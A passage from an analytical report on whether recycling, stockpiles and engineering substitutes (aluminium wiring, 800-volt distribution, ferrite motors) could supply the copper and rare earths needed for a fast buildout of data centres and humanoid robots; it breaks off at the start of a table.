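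The International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017), which gives results from the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, puts the copper in use in 2015 at about 441 million tonnes. More than 26 million tonnes entered use that year, and discarded products contained about 12 million. Recycling International was probably mistaken in reporting the 26 million as end-of-life copper, since the stock could hardly have grown if that much had left it every year.

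S&P Global estimates the stock at over 450 million tonnes, though its chart ends in 2020. If the stock has kept growing by 14 million tonnes a year since 2015, it is now about 580 million tonnes.

A simpler calculation gives rough figures for other metals. If *F* tonnes enter use this year, the flow has grown by a fraction *g* each year, and products last *L* years, the stock is about

*F* × (1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*L*)) / *g*

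For copper in 2015, with 3% growth and a 30-year lifetime, this formula gives 510 million tonnes, 16% more than the detailed model. The other rows in the table use the same formula and may be too high by a similar margin. Their growth rates and lifetimes are assumptions, except for the 7% growth rate for NdPr. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, the source for that rate, reports that demand for magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015.

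| Metal | Annual flow | Growth and lifetime | Stock in use | Years of current output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.9 billion tonnes | 3%, 30 years | 37 billion tonnes | 20 |
| Aluminium | 74 million tonnes | 4.5%, 30 years | 1.2 billion tonnes | 16 |
| Copper | Detailed model, extended to 2025 | | 580 million tonnes | 20 |
| NdPr metal | 92,000 tonnes | 7%, 15 years | 840,000 tonnes | 9 |

These are large quantities even for an extreme buildout. The copper would be enough for 14,500 gigawatts of data centres, and the NdPr for about 900 million humanoid robots. The difficulty is recovering the metal at a useful rate.

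### Why growth keeps scrap below demand

The scrap that recyclers recover in a year is roughly

(metal that entered use *L* years ago) × (share collected) × (share of that recovered as metal)

If scrap dealers collect 60% of the copper in discarded products and processors recover 85% of that, the end-of-life recycling rate is 51%. S&P Global estimates the actual rate at 50%.

Suppose that copper products last 30 years and demand has grown by 3% a year to reach today's 28 million tonnes. Demand 30 years ago would have been 11.5 million tonnes, and the products made from that copper would now be scrap. Recovering half of the copper would supply 5.8 million tonnes, or 21% of current demand. Recovering all of it would supply only 41%, because the world used much less copper 30 years ago. The next table shows the share for different growth rates, each sustained for the full 30 years.

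| Annual growth in demand | Share met by scrap at 50% recovery | Share met at 100% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 74% |
| 3% | 21% | 41% |
| 5% | 12% | 23% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% |

According to Recycling International, copper in use in China rose from under 10 million tonnes in 1990 to over 80 million in 2015. Most of the 2015 stock was therefore less than 25 years old, and much of it will stay in buildings and power lines through the 2030s.

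A buildout that starts now can't change how much metal was installed in the 1990s, but it could raise the recycling rate. If recyclers recovered 90% of the 11.5 million tonnes instead of half, they would produce another 4.6 million tonnes a year, or 16% of current demand. If data centres got all of it, construction could rise from 30 to 145 gigawatts a year. That is 2.3 doublings, which would take about seven years if construction doubled every three years, or a little over two if it doubled every year.

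### Factory offcuts, dead cables and working machines

Factory scrap adds nothing to the total supply, and manufacturers already recycle nearly all of it because it is clean and its composition is known. Extra recycled metal has to come from discarded products, disused equipment still in place, or equipment that still works.

S&P Global notes that much end-of-life copper is abandoned or sent to landfill. If recyclers have missed half of the copper discarded over the past 30 years, and the amount discarded grew by 3% a year to 11.5 million tonnes, they have missed about 110 million tonnes. Nobody seems to know how much of this remains in cable ducts, empty buildings and idle machines. If a quarter does, a share chosen only for illustration, about 28 million tonnes could be recovered, equal to one year of world demand. Recovering 2.8 million tonnes a year would supply enough copper for 70 gigawatts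 of new data centres a year for ten years.

Old electronics in drawers would add little copper. If everyone in the world had two unused phones with 15 grams of copper in each, the total would be about 250,000 tonnes, or 1% of annual demand. If each phone also had one gram of magnet, the phones would contain about 4,600 tonnes of NdPr. That is 5% of a year's sales and enough for five million robots, but recovering it would mean collecting and opening 16 billion phones.

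The cost of labour is one reason people leave this metal in place. At the November price, copper is worth about $12 a kilogram. A worker who costs $30 an hour has to recover 2.5 kilograms an hour to cover the wage alone, while a robot that costs $3 an hour would need to recover only a quarter of a kilogram. The table shows how long the worker and the robot could each spend on an item before the labour cost more than the copper was worth. The weights are rough assumptions, except for the underground cable figure, which is from S&P Global.

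| Item | Copper | Value | Worker at $30 an hour | Robot at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metre of underground transmission cable | 19.5 kg | $237 | 8 hours | 79 hours |
| Motor of a washing machine | 1 kg | $12 | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| Ten metres of house wiring | 0.5 kg | $6 | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| Phone | 15 g | $0.18 | 22 seconds | 4 minutes |

Workers can already pull heavy cable out of a duct at a profit, provided they don't have to dig up the road. Cheap robots would matter more for house wiring and small motors, which contain too little copper to justify the time it takes to dismantle them by hand. A robot that recovered a quarter of a kilogram an hour would replace the 4 to 8 kilograms of copper used to build it within 32 hours. Other costs, such as transport, would remain, and building owners would still have to agree to let robots open their walls.

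A higher copper price would also do little to make working equipment worth stripping. Removing 1% of the copper in use each year would yield 5.8 million tonnes, enough for 145 gigawatts of data centres. But the owner of a working washing machine would want far more than the $12 its motor yields, even if the copper price quadrupled. The best candidates are machines and cables that still work but nobody needs, such as copper telephone lines in streets that now have optical fibre. A government could requisition more, or appeal for it as governments did in wartime scrap drives. Any product stripped early would no longer be available as scrap later.

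### What a high copper price brings out

S&P Global describes scrap supply as more responsive to price than mine supply, especially over several years. When copper is expensive, scrap yards work harder to extract it from mixed material, but in the short term they are limited by how much owners have discarded.

There is little evidence that recent high prices have increased the supply of scrap. Refined copper output from scrap rose 6% in 2025, but S&P Global expects the amount of copper in discarded products to grow by 4% a year anyway, so perhaps only two percentage points of the rise came from higher prices or better collection. Even that estimate is uncertain, because it rests on a single year and some of the scrap was factory offcuts rather than discarded products.

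Furnace capacity is unlikely to be the main limit on scrap supply, at least in China. Over the past decade, the world's smelters have added 8 million tonnes of capacity, while mines have added only 3 million tonnes of copper in concentrate. Many smelters are short of material, and modern ones can process mixed, low-value scrap. Older smelters in the United States can't do this efficiently and would need expensive upgrades.

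S&P Global projects that recyclers will supply 10.4 million tonnes of end-of-life copper in 2040, about 6 million more than now, if the recycling rate rises from 50% to 66%. That would meet a quarter of the 42 million tonnes of demand it projects for that year. It would be a larger share of supply, 34%, because S&P Global expects supply to fall 10 million tonnes short of demand. S&P Global thinks recycling could provide at most about a third of supply, even with very aggressive improvements in collection and processing.

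Other recycling figures differ from these because they count different things. Fraunhofer ISI's *Copper from Cradle to Grave to Reincarnation* (2021) states that about a third of copper supply already comes from recycling, a figure that probably includes factory scrap. Daoud (2026), in *Recycling rates for rare earths could double by 2040*, reports an IEA estimate of only 10% today, rising to 20% by 2040, but that estimate excludes scrap that manufacturers melt and reuse directly. S&P Global's figures imply that end-of-life scrap now meets about 16% of demand.

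S&P Global's figures also imply that products discarded in 2025 contained about 9 million tonnes of copper, less than the 12 million that the Fraunhofer model gives for 2015. If the Fraunhofer figure is right, recyclers recover a smaller share than S&P Global believes and could improve more. An extra 6 million tonnes would be enough for 150 gigawatts of data centres a year, but S&P Global expects total copper demand to grow by 14 million tonnes over the same period.

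### Why so few magnets come back

According to Magzter, recyclers recover less than 1% of rare earths. Cutting and grinding magnets to shape produces a lot of factory scrap, which the IEA's *Rare earth elements* puts at close to 75% of the recycled supply of magnet metals. McKinsey expects recovery of this scrap to reach technical limits, leaving little more to gain from it. It thinks supply from discarded products could remain at only a few thousand tonnes.

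Many discarded magnets never reach a recycler who could use them. The IEA reports that recycling rates for electronic waste are 55% in Germany and 50% in the United States, but only 23% in Japan and less than 3% in Southeast Asia. Even when a recycler receives the product, the magnet is often small, unlabelled and hard to remove. Car shredders recover the copper and aluminium, but the magnets stick to the steel, and the rare earths are lost in slag when mills melt it.

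Recycling targets have done little to change this, because most count total weight. A recycler can meet them by recovering steel and plastic and ignoring a few grams of magnet. *The role of industrial actors in the circular economy* (Cimprich, Young and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that mass-based measures tend to miss materials used in small amounts. The European Union plans to make manufacturers label the weight, position and composition of magnets by the end of 2028 and use a minimum share of recycled material by 2032. Some European tenders for offshore wind farms already require developers to recycle up to 75% of the magnets in their turbines.

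The magnets in electric cars are large enough to be worth removing. If a quarter of their weight is NdPr and all their heavy rare earths are dysprosium, the average car's magnets contain oxides worth about $330 at the prices outside China given earlier, or about $65 at Chinese prices. A European recycler could pay for an hour's work to remove the motor and still have most of the $330 left to cover processing.

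But few electric cars are old enough to scrap. S&P Global puts sales in 2010 at about 10,000. If cars last 15 years, the cars scrapped in 2025 contained enough NdPr for only about 4,000 humanoids, and owners won't scrap most of the millions sold in 2025 until around 2040. Wind turbines will also provide more magnets. REEPRODUCE (2026), a European recycling project, expects Europe to generate about half of the world's magnet scrap from wind turbines and a quarter of the world's magnet scrap from electric cars by 2030. Across all products, the IEA expects the supply of end-of-life magnet material to grow by 50% by 2035, or about 4% a year.

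Recycled lithium is on a similar timetable. Daoud reports that the IEA projects its supply will increase 25-fold, to around 250,000 tonnes a year, but not until 2050.

### The plants that recycle magnets

David Merriman of Project Blue told S&P Global (2026) that recycling capacity outside China is "minuscule" compared with China's. Chinese recyclers can collect scrap from nearby magnet factories, while recyclers elsewhere have to rely more on old products, which are harder to find and dismantle.

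HyProMag opened Britain's first commercial magnet recycling plant in Birmingham on 15 January 2026. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Site visit* gives its full capacity as 300 tonnes of magnets a year, while Project Blue's *Mkango, HyProMag and the University of Birmingham open the Tyseley Rare Earth* (2026) gives a range of 100 to 300 tonnes, depending on how many shifts it runs. The plant uses hydrogen to break old magnets into powder, which it can turn into new magnets without separating the elements. Skipping separation saves energy, but powder from car magnets contains more dysprosium than most robots need.

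Caremag, a larger plant in the south of France, will separate the elements, so magnet makers could spread the dysprosium across more magnets. SMM's *Caremag SAS to Launch Europe’s First Large-Scale Rare-Earth Recycling and Refining Plant* (2026) reports that the plant will process 2,000 tonnes of magnets and 5,000 tonnes of mining concentrate a year, starting in late 2026. Its owner had aimed to start in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fastmarkets' *Rare earth magnet recycling technology branches out*. Cyclic Materials, a Canadian company, is building a plant in South Carolina that will initially be able to process 2,000 tonnes of magnets a year, according to SMM's *Canadian Neo and Cyclic Materials Partner on Rare Earth Recycling* (2026). It will also recycle scrap from a magnet factory in Estonia, so not all of its output will be additional supply.

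Together, the three plants could process about 4,300 tonnes of magnets a year. If they lost nothing, they would recover around 1,200 tonnes of NdPr, which is 1.4% of world sales and enough for 1.3 million humanoids. The American company ReElement and South Korea's POSCO International also plan a rare-earth processing plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes a year, which they hope to have fully running in the second half of 2027.

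Recycling could become much more important later. The IEA calculates that, with supportive policies, it could cut the need for newly mined magnet rare earths by 35% by 2050. Robots could speed this up by dismantling motors cheaply, and robot makers could design magnets that are easy to find and remove. Recyclers would still have to wait for most of the cars and turbines that contain these magnets to wear out.

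### When robots return their own metal

Robots wear out sooner than buildings or cars, so their metal should be available as scrap sooner. But in a fast buildout, factories would be making far more robots by then. If output doubles every *T* years and each robot lasts *L* years, the number of robots that wear out in a given year is 2^(−*L*/*T*) times that year's production. The table shows what share of the metal for new robots could come from worn-out ones if recyclers recovered all their metal and designs stayed the same.

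| Robot lifetime | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% | 31% |
| 7 years | 0.8% | 20% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 10% |

If robot production doubled every year, old robots would supply almost none of the metal needed for new ones. If production then levelled off and each robot lasted seven years, then seven years later retired robots would supply almost as much metal as new ones needed, minus recycling losses. Factories would still need other sources for nearly all the magnets in the first fleet.

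## Government stockpiles and commercial inventories

Metal in a warehouse is already refined and could reach builders within weeks, whereas scrap has to be collected and melted first. But there isn't much warehouse metal. The warehouses of the three main metal exchanges, in London, New York and Shanghai, hold enough copper for about 27 gigawatts of data centres, which is less than the 30 gigawatts of construction that S&P Global expects each year.

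Producers hold metal until it is shipped or sold, and manufacturers keep enough to continue working if a delivery is late. Traders hold it to profit from price differences between places or dates. If the price of copper for delivery in three months exceeds today's price by enough to cover storage and interest, a trader can buy copper now, sell a futures contract and store the metal until delivery. When copper for immediate delivery costs more than copper for later delivery, holding it loses money and stocks tend to shrink. Governments store metal in case of war or embargo, and sometimes hold metal they acquired for other purposes, such as the silver that the US Treasury lent to industry in the Second World War.

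The exchanges publish how much metal is held in the warehouses they approve for sellers to deliver to when settling futures contracts. Analysts call these stocks visible. Most other stocks are private, so a rise in visible stocks may only mean that metal has moved from one warehouse to another. This probably happened in London in August 2026, when the premium for immediate delivery of copper reached its highest level in nearly five years. SMM's *Short Squeeze → Massive Delivery to LME → Market Normalizes* (2026) describes how holders then delivered large amounts of copper to exchange warehouses and the premium fell.

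### Fourteen days of copper

The usual measure of a stock is how many days it would last, or inventory divided by daily consumption. The world used 21.4 million tonnes of refined copper in the first nine months of 2026, or about 78,000 tonnes a day, according to International Copper Study Group (ICSG) figures in ПРАЙМ's *Мировое производство рафинированной меди за девять месяцев выросло на 1,4%* (2026).

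The New York figure below comes from finanzen.at's *US copper stockpiles conceal growing global supply crunch* (2026), the London figure from finanzen.at's *Copper price jumps most since January as short sellers retreat* (2026), and the Shanghai figure from the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

| Exchange | Date in 2026 | Copper (tonnes) | Days of world consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (Comex) | October | 718,000 | 9.2 |
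| London (LME) | 26 November | 338,000 | 4.3 |
| Shanghai (SHFE) | End of November | 35,000 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1,091,000 | 14 |

The London exchange has warehouses in ports around the world, including New Orleans and Baltimore. In November about 94% of the copper in the London and New York systems was in the United States, according to an estimate by the commodities broker Marex cited in Antena 3's *Prețul cuprului s-a prăbușit cu peste 2.000 de dolari pe tonă*. That leaves roughly 100,000 tonnes of visible copper in the rest of the world, including Shanghai, or just over one day of world consumption. BMO said in November that exchange stocks covered about two days, which makes sense only if BMO excluded the American warehouses.

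Macquarie puts total US copper stocks at about 1.6 million tonnes, according to SMM's *Trump's tariff threat built over 1 million tonnes of US copper stockpiles*, so perhaps 600,000 tonnes are in private storage outside the exchanges. Nobody has a reliable total for the world.

Stocks of a minor metal can equal years of production. When the Fanya Metal Exchange collapsed, its warehouses reportedly held about 3,600 tonnes of indium, or about 1,200 days of current world output. A court later auctioned the indium, and how much of it remains in storage isn't publicly known. An estimate of next year's indium supply could therefore be badly wrong even if every smelter reported its output accurately.

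### How a tariff threat filled American warehouses

In February 2025 the US government began to investigate whether copper imports threatened national security, a step that can lead to a tariff. Traders rushed to import metal before one could take effect. According to a GEM Mining Consulting study reported by finanzen.at, copper cost an average of $1,120 a tonne more in New York than in London from February to July, and $2,230 more in July alone. On 30 July the government announced a 50% tariff that excluded refined cathodes, and the New York premium collapsed.

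Of the 633,000 tonnes of copper added to Comex stocks since the investigation began, 77% came after the July announcement, even though the New York premium averaged only $156 in that period, almost the same as in 2024. GEM concludes that traders were responding to uncertainty about the proposed tariff on refined copper. Holding copper in the US can make sense even if the tariff is unlikely. At a copper price of $13,000 a tonne, a 15% tariff would add up to $1,950 to the value of a tonne already in the country. If keeping it there costs an extra $200 (an assumed figure), the trader breaks even when the chance of a tariff is about 10%.

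The Commerce Department submitted an update on the copper market on 30 June 2026, and many traders expected a tariff decision by 28 September, but that date passed without one, according to SMM's *The U.S. Copper Tariff Trade Is Fading* (2026). US warehouses took in a record 225,000 tonnes in July, as Investing News Network reports, and London exchange stocks fell from 325,000 tonnes at the end of June to 231,000 in early October. Comex's share of the copper held by the three exchanges rose from an average of 16% between 2015 and 2024 to 69% by October 2026.

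As in 2025, the world balance is a poor guide to conditions outside the United States. The ICSG forecasts a world surplus of 104,000 tonnes for 2026, while Goldman Sachs estimates a deficit of about 950,000 tonnes outside the United States. Both figures could be right if the United States takes in about a million tonnes more than it uses.

Copper stocks would last far longer in the United States than in China. American manufacturers probably use around 2 million tonnes of refined copper a year, judging by last year's output and imports minus what went into storage. At that rate, 1.6 million tonnes would last almost ten months. China accounts for 59% of world consumption, or about 46,000 tonnes a day. Stocks in its main trading regions had fallen below 60,000 tonnes by 30 November, enough for about 1.3 days, according to 东方财富网's *铜社会库存降至6万吨下方 区域走势分化* (2026). That figure leaves out the government's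 reserves and probably what manufacturers keep on their own sites, so Chinese cable makers could have kept running for longer, but they had little protection against late shipments.

The November shipments to China began as traders came to doubt that Washington would impose the tariff, especially after the Democrats won the midterm elections. The Chinese premium was more than twice the cost of shipping, and traders took metal first from Long Beach in California, then from New Orleans and Baltimore. One trader told the Financial Times that hundreds of thousands of tonnes could reach China by February. The rest of the world can therefore draw on the American stock, but only while Washington holds off on a tariff, because a duty would give owners a strong reason to leave the metal where it is.

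### What governments hold

Governments publish much less about their stocks than exchanges do, and some of the figures below are old or secret.

| Reserve | Contents | Size | When the government can release metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Defense Stockpile | Mainly minor and alloying metals, such as tungsten, chromium and germanium | Roughly $1 billion in 2023 | When the president decides that national defence requires it, or in a war or national emergency |
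| Project Vault (United States) | Materials that participating manufacturers choose | Up to $12 billion in funding, most of it unspent | A separate company runs the reserve and supplies manufacturers during disruptions |
| Japan's rare-metal stockpile | More than 30 metals | Usually 60 days of national consumption, with more for some metals; tonnages are secret | When supply is interrupted |
| China's state reserves | Copper, aluminium, zinc and many others | Secret; outside estimates for copper are often 1.5 to 2 million tonnes | At the government's discretion |

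The Pentagon's Defense Logistics Agency manages the National Defense Stockpile, which dates from 1939. Congress had most of it sold after the Cold War, then provided $2 billion in 2025 to rebuild it. The law reserves it for national defence and forbids its use to influence prices, so a civilian data-centre builder couldn't expect metal from it just because the market was tight. The stockpile has also held little or no copper for decades.

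Project Vault, a minerals reserve that the US government announced in February 2026, is meant for civilian manufacturers. The Export-Import Bank, a government lender, can provide up to $10 billion and private investors another $2 billion, according to Ámbito's *Minerales críticos*. A company called VaultCo runs the reserve, which can hold any of the 60 minerals on the government's critical list. The trading companies Glencore and Mercuria have each committed $500 million. Manufacturers decide what to store, and VaultCo planned to choose a first group of more than a dozen manufacturers that could borrow up to $1 billion in total, ПРАЙМ reported in October. One early delivery was a trial shipment of 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper, equal to about four hours of world consumption.

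Filling the reserve could worsen shortages at first. Defence companies have warned that its purchases could raise the prices of scarce materials, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). The reserve may also be unable to buy some metals even with enough money. *Mercuria commits $500 million to US strategic minerals reserve initiative* (Sinha, 2026) reports that some Chinese rare-earth suppliers are refusing to ship to the United States because they fear repercussions from Beijing.

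Japan has stored rare metals since 1983 and sets its targets in days of consumption. These targets are easy to compare across metals, but the stock needed to meet them grows with demand. If robot makers doubled Japan's use of dysprosium, a 60-day stock would last 30 days unless the government bought more.

China doesn't disclose the size of its reserves, but in 2021, when metal prices were high, it sold about 110,000 tonnes of copper from them to manufacturers in four auctions. That is less than two and a half days of China's current consumption, so the sales probably did more to discourage speculators than to relieve a shortage. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026), the ICSG's estimate of Chinese demand ignores changes in unreported stocks held by the state, producers, consumers and traders. If the state bought 500,000 tonnes in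 a year, the estimate would count that copper as used by factories.

### What a year's supply would cost

A large stockpile of a minor metal costs far less than one of copper. The table shows what a year of world supply would cost at the recent prices given earlier, using prices outside China for the rare earths.

| Metal | One year of world supply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 28 million tonnes | $340 billion |
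| NdPr oxide | 108,000 tonnes | $13 billion |
| Dysprosium oxide | 3,100 tonnes | $11 billion |
| Gallium | 900 tonnes | $0.5 billion |
| Indium | 1,100 tonnes | $0.4 billion |

Project Vault's entire budget could buy just under a million tonnes of copper, or about 13 days of world consumption. Smith (2026) points out in *Trump tariff threat built a US copper mountain* that traders have already accumulated more than that in the United States without public money. The same budget could in theory buy a year's supply of gallium and indium instead, with $11 billion left over.

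A stock of 900 tonnes of gallium, a year's supply, would help data-centre builders. If they needed 100 tonnes a year at first and took all of it from the stock, the 900 tonnes would last almost three years with demand doubling every year, or almost five with it doubling every three years. That may be long enough to install recovery units at several alumina refineries.

Accumulating the gallium stock would be harder than paying for it. A buyer taking 10% of world output would need ten years to fill it, and even buying at that rate could raise the price sharply. Idle plants could produce enough in a little over a year, but most of them are in China. A stockpile for a fast buildout would therefore have to be filled before the buildout needed the metal.

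### How many months the copper would last

The next table divides three estimates of copper stocks by three levels of extra demand, assuming that mines and recyclers continue to meet ordinary demand and that the buildout takes all its extra copper from stocks. The second estimate replaces the American exchange stocks with Macquarie's total for the country. The third adds 2 million tonnes for China's reserves, the top of the usual range of estimates.

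| Extra demand per year | Data centres at 40 tonnes per megawatt | Visible stocks (1.1 million tonnes) | With private US stocks (1.7 million) | With China's estimated reserves (3.7 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tonnes | 25 GW | 13 months | 20 months | 44 months |
| 3 million tonnes | 75 GW | 4 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 10 million tonnes | 250 GW | 6 weeks | 2 months | 4 months |

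In practice, stocks would cover shorter periods than these. Warehouses can't be emptied without leaving some manufacturers short, and China is unlikely to release its reserves to foreign builders. Prices would also rise long before stocks ran out.

A growing buildout would need little extra copper at first, so the same stock would last longer than the middle row suggests. If construction started at 30 gigawatts a year and visible stocks supplied all the copper for growth beyond that level, they would last about 16 months with a one-year doubling time and two and a half years with a three-year doubling time. But when the stocks ran out in the faster case, builders would be completing 77 gigawatts a year and would suddenly need almost 2 million tonnes of copper a year from other sources.

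Stocks are much better at covering temporary interruptions. The mine disruptions of 2025 cut copper output by about 445,000 tonnes, less than half of today's visible stocks. A stock can also keep factories running through an embargo, or until a new refinery opens, if it contains the right metal in a form they can use. Someone then has to refill it. The ICSG forecasts a copper surplus of 368,000 tonnes for 2027. At that rate, replacing the copper now in exchange warehouses would take three years, assuming the buildout did not use up the surplus.

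## Engineering around scarce metals in motors, wiring and batteries

Engineers can replace a scarce metal with a plentiful one, or use less of it in the same product, which the industry calls thrifting. A design that needs less copper saves it in every unit built afterwards, whereas a tonne of stockpiled copper can be used only once. If each unit needs half as much metal, the same supply is enough for twice as many units. The new part is usually heavier, larger or hotter than the old one, and it has to pass tests before anyone relies on it.

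### Aluminium cables

Silver is the only metal that conducts electricity better than copper, but mines produce about a thousandth as much silver as copper. Aluminium is the practical alternative. Reuters' *Factbox-Why companies are swapping copper for aluminium* (2026) puts aluminium's conductivity at 61% of copper's and says copper weighs about 3.3 times as much for the same volume. To carry the same current with the same losses, an aluminium conductor needs 1.64 times the cross-section of a copper one (1 / 0.61). A round aluminium wire would be 28% wider but weigh half as much.

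Half a tonne of aluminium can thus replace a tonne of copper. Replacing 20,000 tonnes of copper, half of what a one-gigawatt data centre contains, would take 10,000 tonnes of aluminium. At roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, smelting that aluminium would use as much electricity as the finished site uses in six days. Doing this for 100 gigawatts of new data centres a year would take 1 million tonnes of aluminium, or 1.4% of primary output.

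At recent prices, switching from copper to aluminium would save about $215 million per gigawatt. That is little compared with the billions of dollars that the site's processors cost, so data-centre owners have little reason to risk using aluminium unless they can't get copper.

The main risk with aluminium wiring is at the joints. The metal forms an insulating oxide and slowly deforms under a clamp, so a poorly made connection can loosen and overheat. Bad connections caused fires in American houses built with aluminium wiring in the 1960s and 1970s. Better alloys and plated connectors have since reduced the problem.

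Space is the other difficulty. S&P Global calls copper "non-negotiable" in dense AI clusters, where thicker cables could block airflow. But Bizcommunity's *Data-centre growth set to trigger massive demand for aluminium and copper* reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that power and grid infrastructure needs three to four times more metal than the data centres themselves. Aluminium suits many of the cables in that infrastructure.

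### From 54 to 800 volts

Electrical power is voltage times current, so raising the voltage reduces the current a conductor must carry for the same power. A one-megawatt rack draws about 18,500 amps at 54 volts and 1,250 at 800 volts, nearly 15 times less. If the current per square millimetre stays the same, the busbar in NVIDIA's example shrinks from 200 kilograms to about 14, saving less than 0.2 tonnes per megawatt.

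The larger saving is in the cables and busbars between the power room and the racks. NVIDIA claims that distributing power there at 800 volts DC instead of 415 volts AC lets a conductor of the same size carry 85% more power and cuts copper use by 45%. A 415-volt AC supply uses three phase conductors, each delivering about 240 watts per amp. An 800-volt DC supply uses two conductors, each delivering 400 watts per amp, or 67% more. AC also tends to deliver less useful power than the product of its voltage and current. If that shortfall is 10%, the DC advantage rises to about 85%, so NVIDIA's claim looks sound.

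Another NVIDIA page puts the advantage at 157%, which looks too high. Multiplying 800/415 by 4/3, for three wires instead of four, gives that figure but leaves out the factor of √3 in three-phase power. Including it lowers the result to 48%.

Suppose that these cables and busbars contain 10 of a site's 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Cutting that copper by 45% would save 4.5 tonnes, about the same as the 4 to 5 tonnes that S&P Global expects to be saved by replacing copper data cables between racks with optical fibre. Together with the saving from the rack busbars, these two changes would reduce the total to around 31 tonnes. Copper demand would then reach any given level 13 months later if the buildout doubled every three years, or a little over four months later if it doubled every year.

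The change to 800 volts shows how long a new electrical design can take to spread. In 2025 NVIDIA planned full-scale production of 800-volt data centres for 2027, alongside its Kyber rack. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which attributes Kyber's delay to a circuit board that is hard to manufacture. NVIDIA expects the power equipment to arrive separately, with 800-volt power racks in the second half of 2026 and equipment that supplies whole rows in 2027, according to 網管人's *為何擴展 AI 運算效能需要全新電力架構*. Компьютерное Обозрение's *TrendForce* reports a forecast of wide deployment in 2028.

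The first power racks connect to a building's existing alternating-current system, so they save little of the copper used upstream. NVIDIA also lists safety, standards and training as obstacles to using direct current throughout a site. Direct current is harder to interrupt in a fault because alternating current drops to zero many times a second, and an electric arc can go out at those moments.

### How much copper other users could still replace

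Data centres that keep using copper still benefit when other buyers switch to aluminium, but S&P Global thinks most of the feasible substitution has already happened. Overhead power lines fit this view, since aluminium conductors already account for over 90% of new high-voltage lines in China, according to Mysteel's *Aluminum-for-copper substitution as structural shift rather than turning point* (2026).

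Chinese air conditioner factories could replace a lot of copper with aluminium by adopting a design that other companies already sell. A typical Chinese household unit contains 7 to 12 kilograms of copper, just over half of it in the heat exchanger. Mysteel puts the share of aluminium heat exchangers at 40 to 50% among American and Japanese manufacturers but below 10% in China. Carmakers could also replace more copper. Reuters' *Ferrari and BMW join Tesla, China in switch from copper* cites an estimate by the aluminium producer Hydro that about 85% of the busbars in cars are still copper.

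Substitution seems to have accelerated as copper has become more expensive. A study reported by the International Copper Association Australia (2020) found that it affected less than 1% of copper demand in 2019. The bank JPMorgan puts the figure at about 2% in 2026 and, in one scenario, about 6% in 2030, though it may define substitution differently. The increase of four percentage points would free about 1.1 million tonnes of copper a year, enough for another 28 gigawatts of data centres. Annual construction could then almost double, from 30 to 58 gigawatts. Freeing that much copper would take four years, which is soon enough if the buildout doubles every three years but far too late if it doubles every year.

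Mysteel expects slower progress. It estimates that switching to aluminium will save Chinese air-conditioner makers only 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of copper a year up to 2027, because new production lines take time to build, and 170,000 to 290,000 tonnes by 2030. The highest of these figures is about a sixth of the 1.7 million tonnes in JPMorgan's scenario, so cars and power grids would have to provide much of the rest. Mysteel puts the copper replaced in low-voltage grids in 2025 at around 80,000 tonnes.

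Companies start to consider aluminium when copper costs 3.5 to 4 times as much per tonne, and in June 2026 the ratio was about 4.2. In *Copper substitution*, Wood Mackenzie argues that manufacturers look at the total saving after paying for redesign and new production equipment, rather than the price ratio. It expects copper to lose market share gradually. At Prysmian, the largest cable maker, aluminium's share of the metal by weight has risen by only three percentage points in five years, to 40%.

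S&P Global therefore seems too pessimistic about how much copper users could eventually replace, but its forecast may still be right for the next few years. Some of the remaining limits on substitution come from standards. For example, Mysteel says China's medium-voltage networks require copper, but American utilities have long used aluminium in many medium-voltage cables.

### Motors for a hand, a hip and a wheel

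Ferrite magnets consist mainly of iron oxide and contain no neodymium or dysprosium. Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be about 30% heavier to produce the same torque. Assuming a 60-kilogram robot has 15 kilograms of motors, ferrite would add 4.5 kilograms, and the robot's legs would need slightly more torque to carry the extra weight.

A larger motor is tolerable in a hip or shoulder, which has room for it. It is much worse in a hand, where space is short and every extra gram also loads the wrist, elbow and shoulder. Ferrite becomes harder to demagnetise as it warms up, which is an advantage in hot joints. It is easier to demagnetise in the cold, which could matter for robots that work outdoors.

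Alden thinks ferrite could probably work in most joints. If only the hands kept their NdFeB magnets, and those were 15% of the original magnet weight, each robot would need 85% less NdPr. The same supply could then support about 6.7 times as many robots (2.7 more doublings of production). The 15% is an assumption, though it fits Alden's description of the hands' share as modest.

Motors without permanent magnets create their magnetic field by running current through extra coils or inducing it in the rotor. Renault has sold cars with such motors since 2012, and BMW is developing them for its next electric cars. They suit wheels, which spend most of their time turning. A robot's arm often has to hold still under load, and a magnet-free motor would draw extra current throughout, which drains the battery and heats the joint. Even in cars, these motors typically need larger batteries for the same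 performance, according to S&P Global. Designs with coils on the rotor also need more copper.

Gears let a joint use a smaller motor. Ignoring friction, a joint that needs 100 newton-metres of torque requires 10 from its motor with a 10:1 gear, but only 1 with a 100:1 gear, though the smaller motor has to turn ten times as fast. Higher gear ratios also make the joint harder to push backwards, because the inertia of a given rotor felt at the joint rises with the square of the ratio. A stiff hip absorbs the shock of a footstep poorly, and friction in a finger's gears makes it harder to sense a light touch through the motor. Moving from the low-ratio designs at the top of Alden's range to the high-ratio ones at the bottom would cut magnet weight from 4.5 to 2 kilograms, equivalent to 1.2 doublings of magnet supply.

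Manufacturers can use less dysprosium without redesigning the motor. In grain-boundary diffusion, they coat a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it for hours, so that the metal spreads inwards between the crystals. This works best in thin magnets because the metal doesn't travel far. Alden's figures for robots already assume that this process halves the dysprosium, so subtracting that saving from them would count it twice. Better cooling could reduce the amount further. If it kept the motor cool enough to use an H-grade magnet instead of an SH-grade one, the magnet would need a third less dysprosium.

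| Part of the robot | Most suitable option | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
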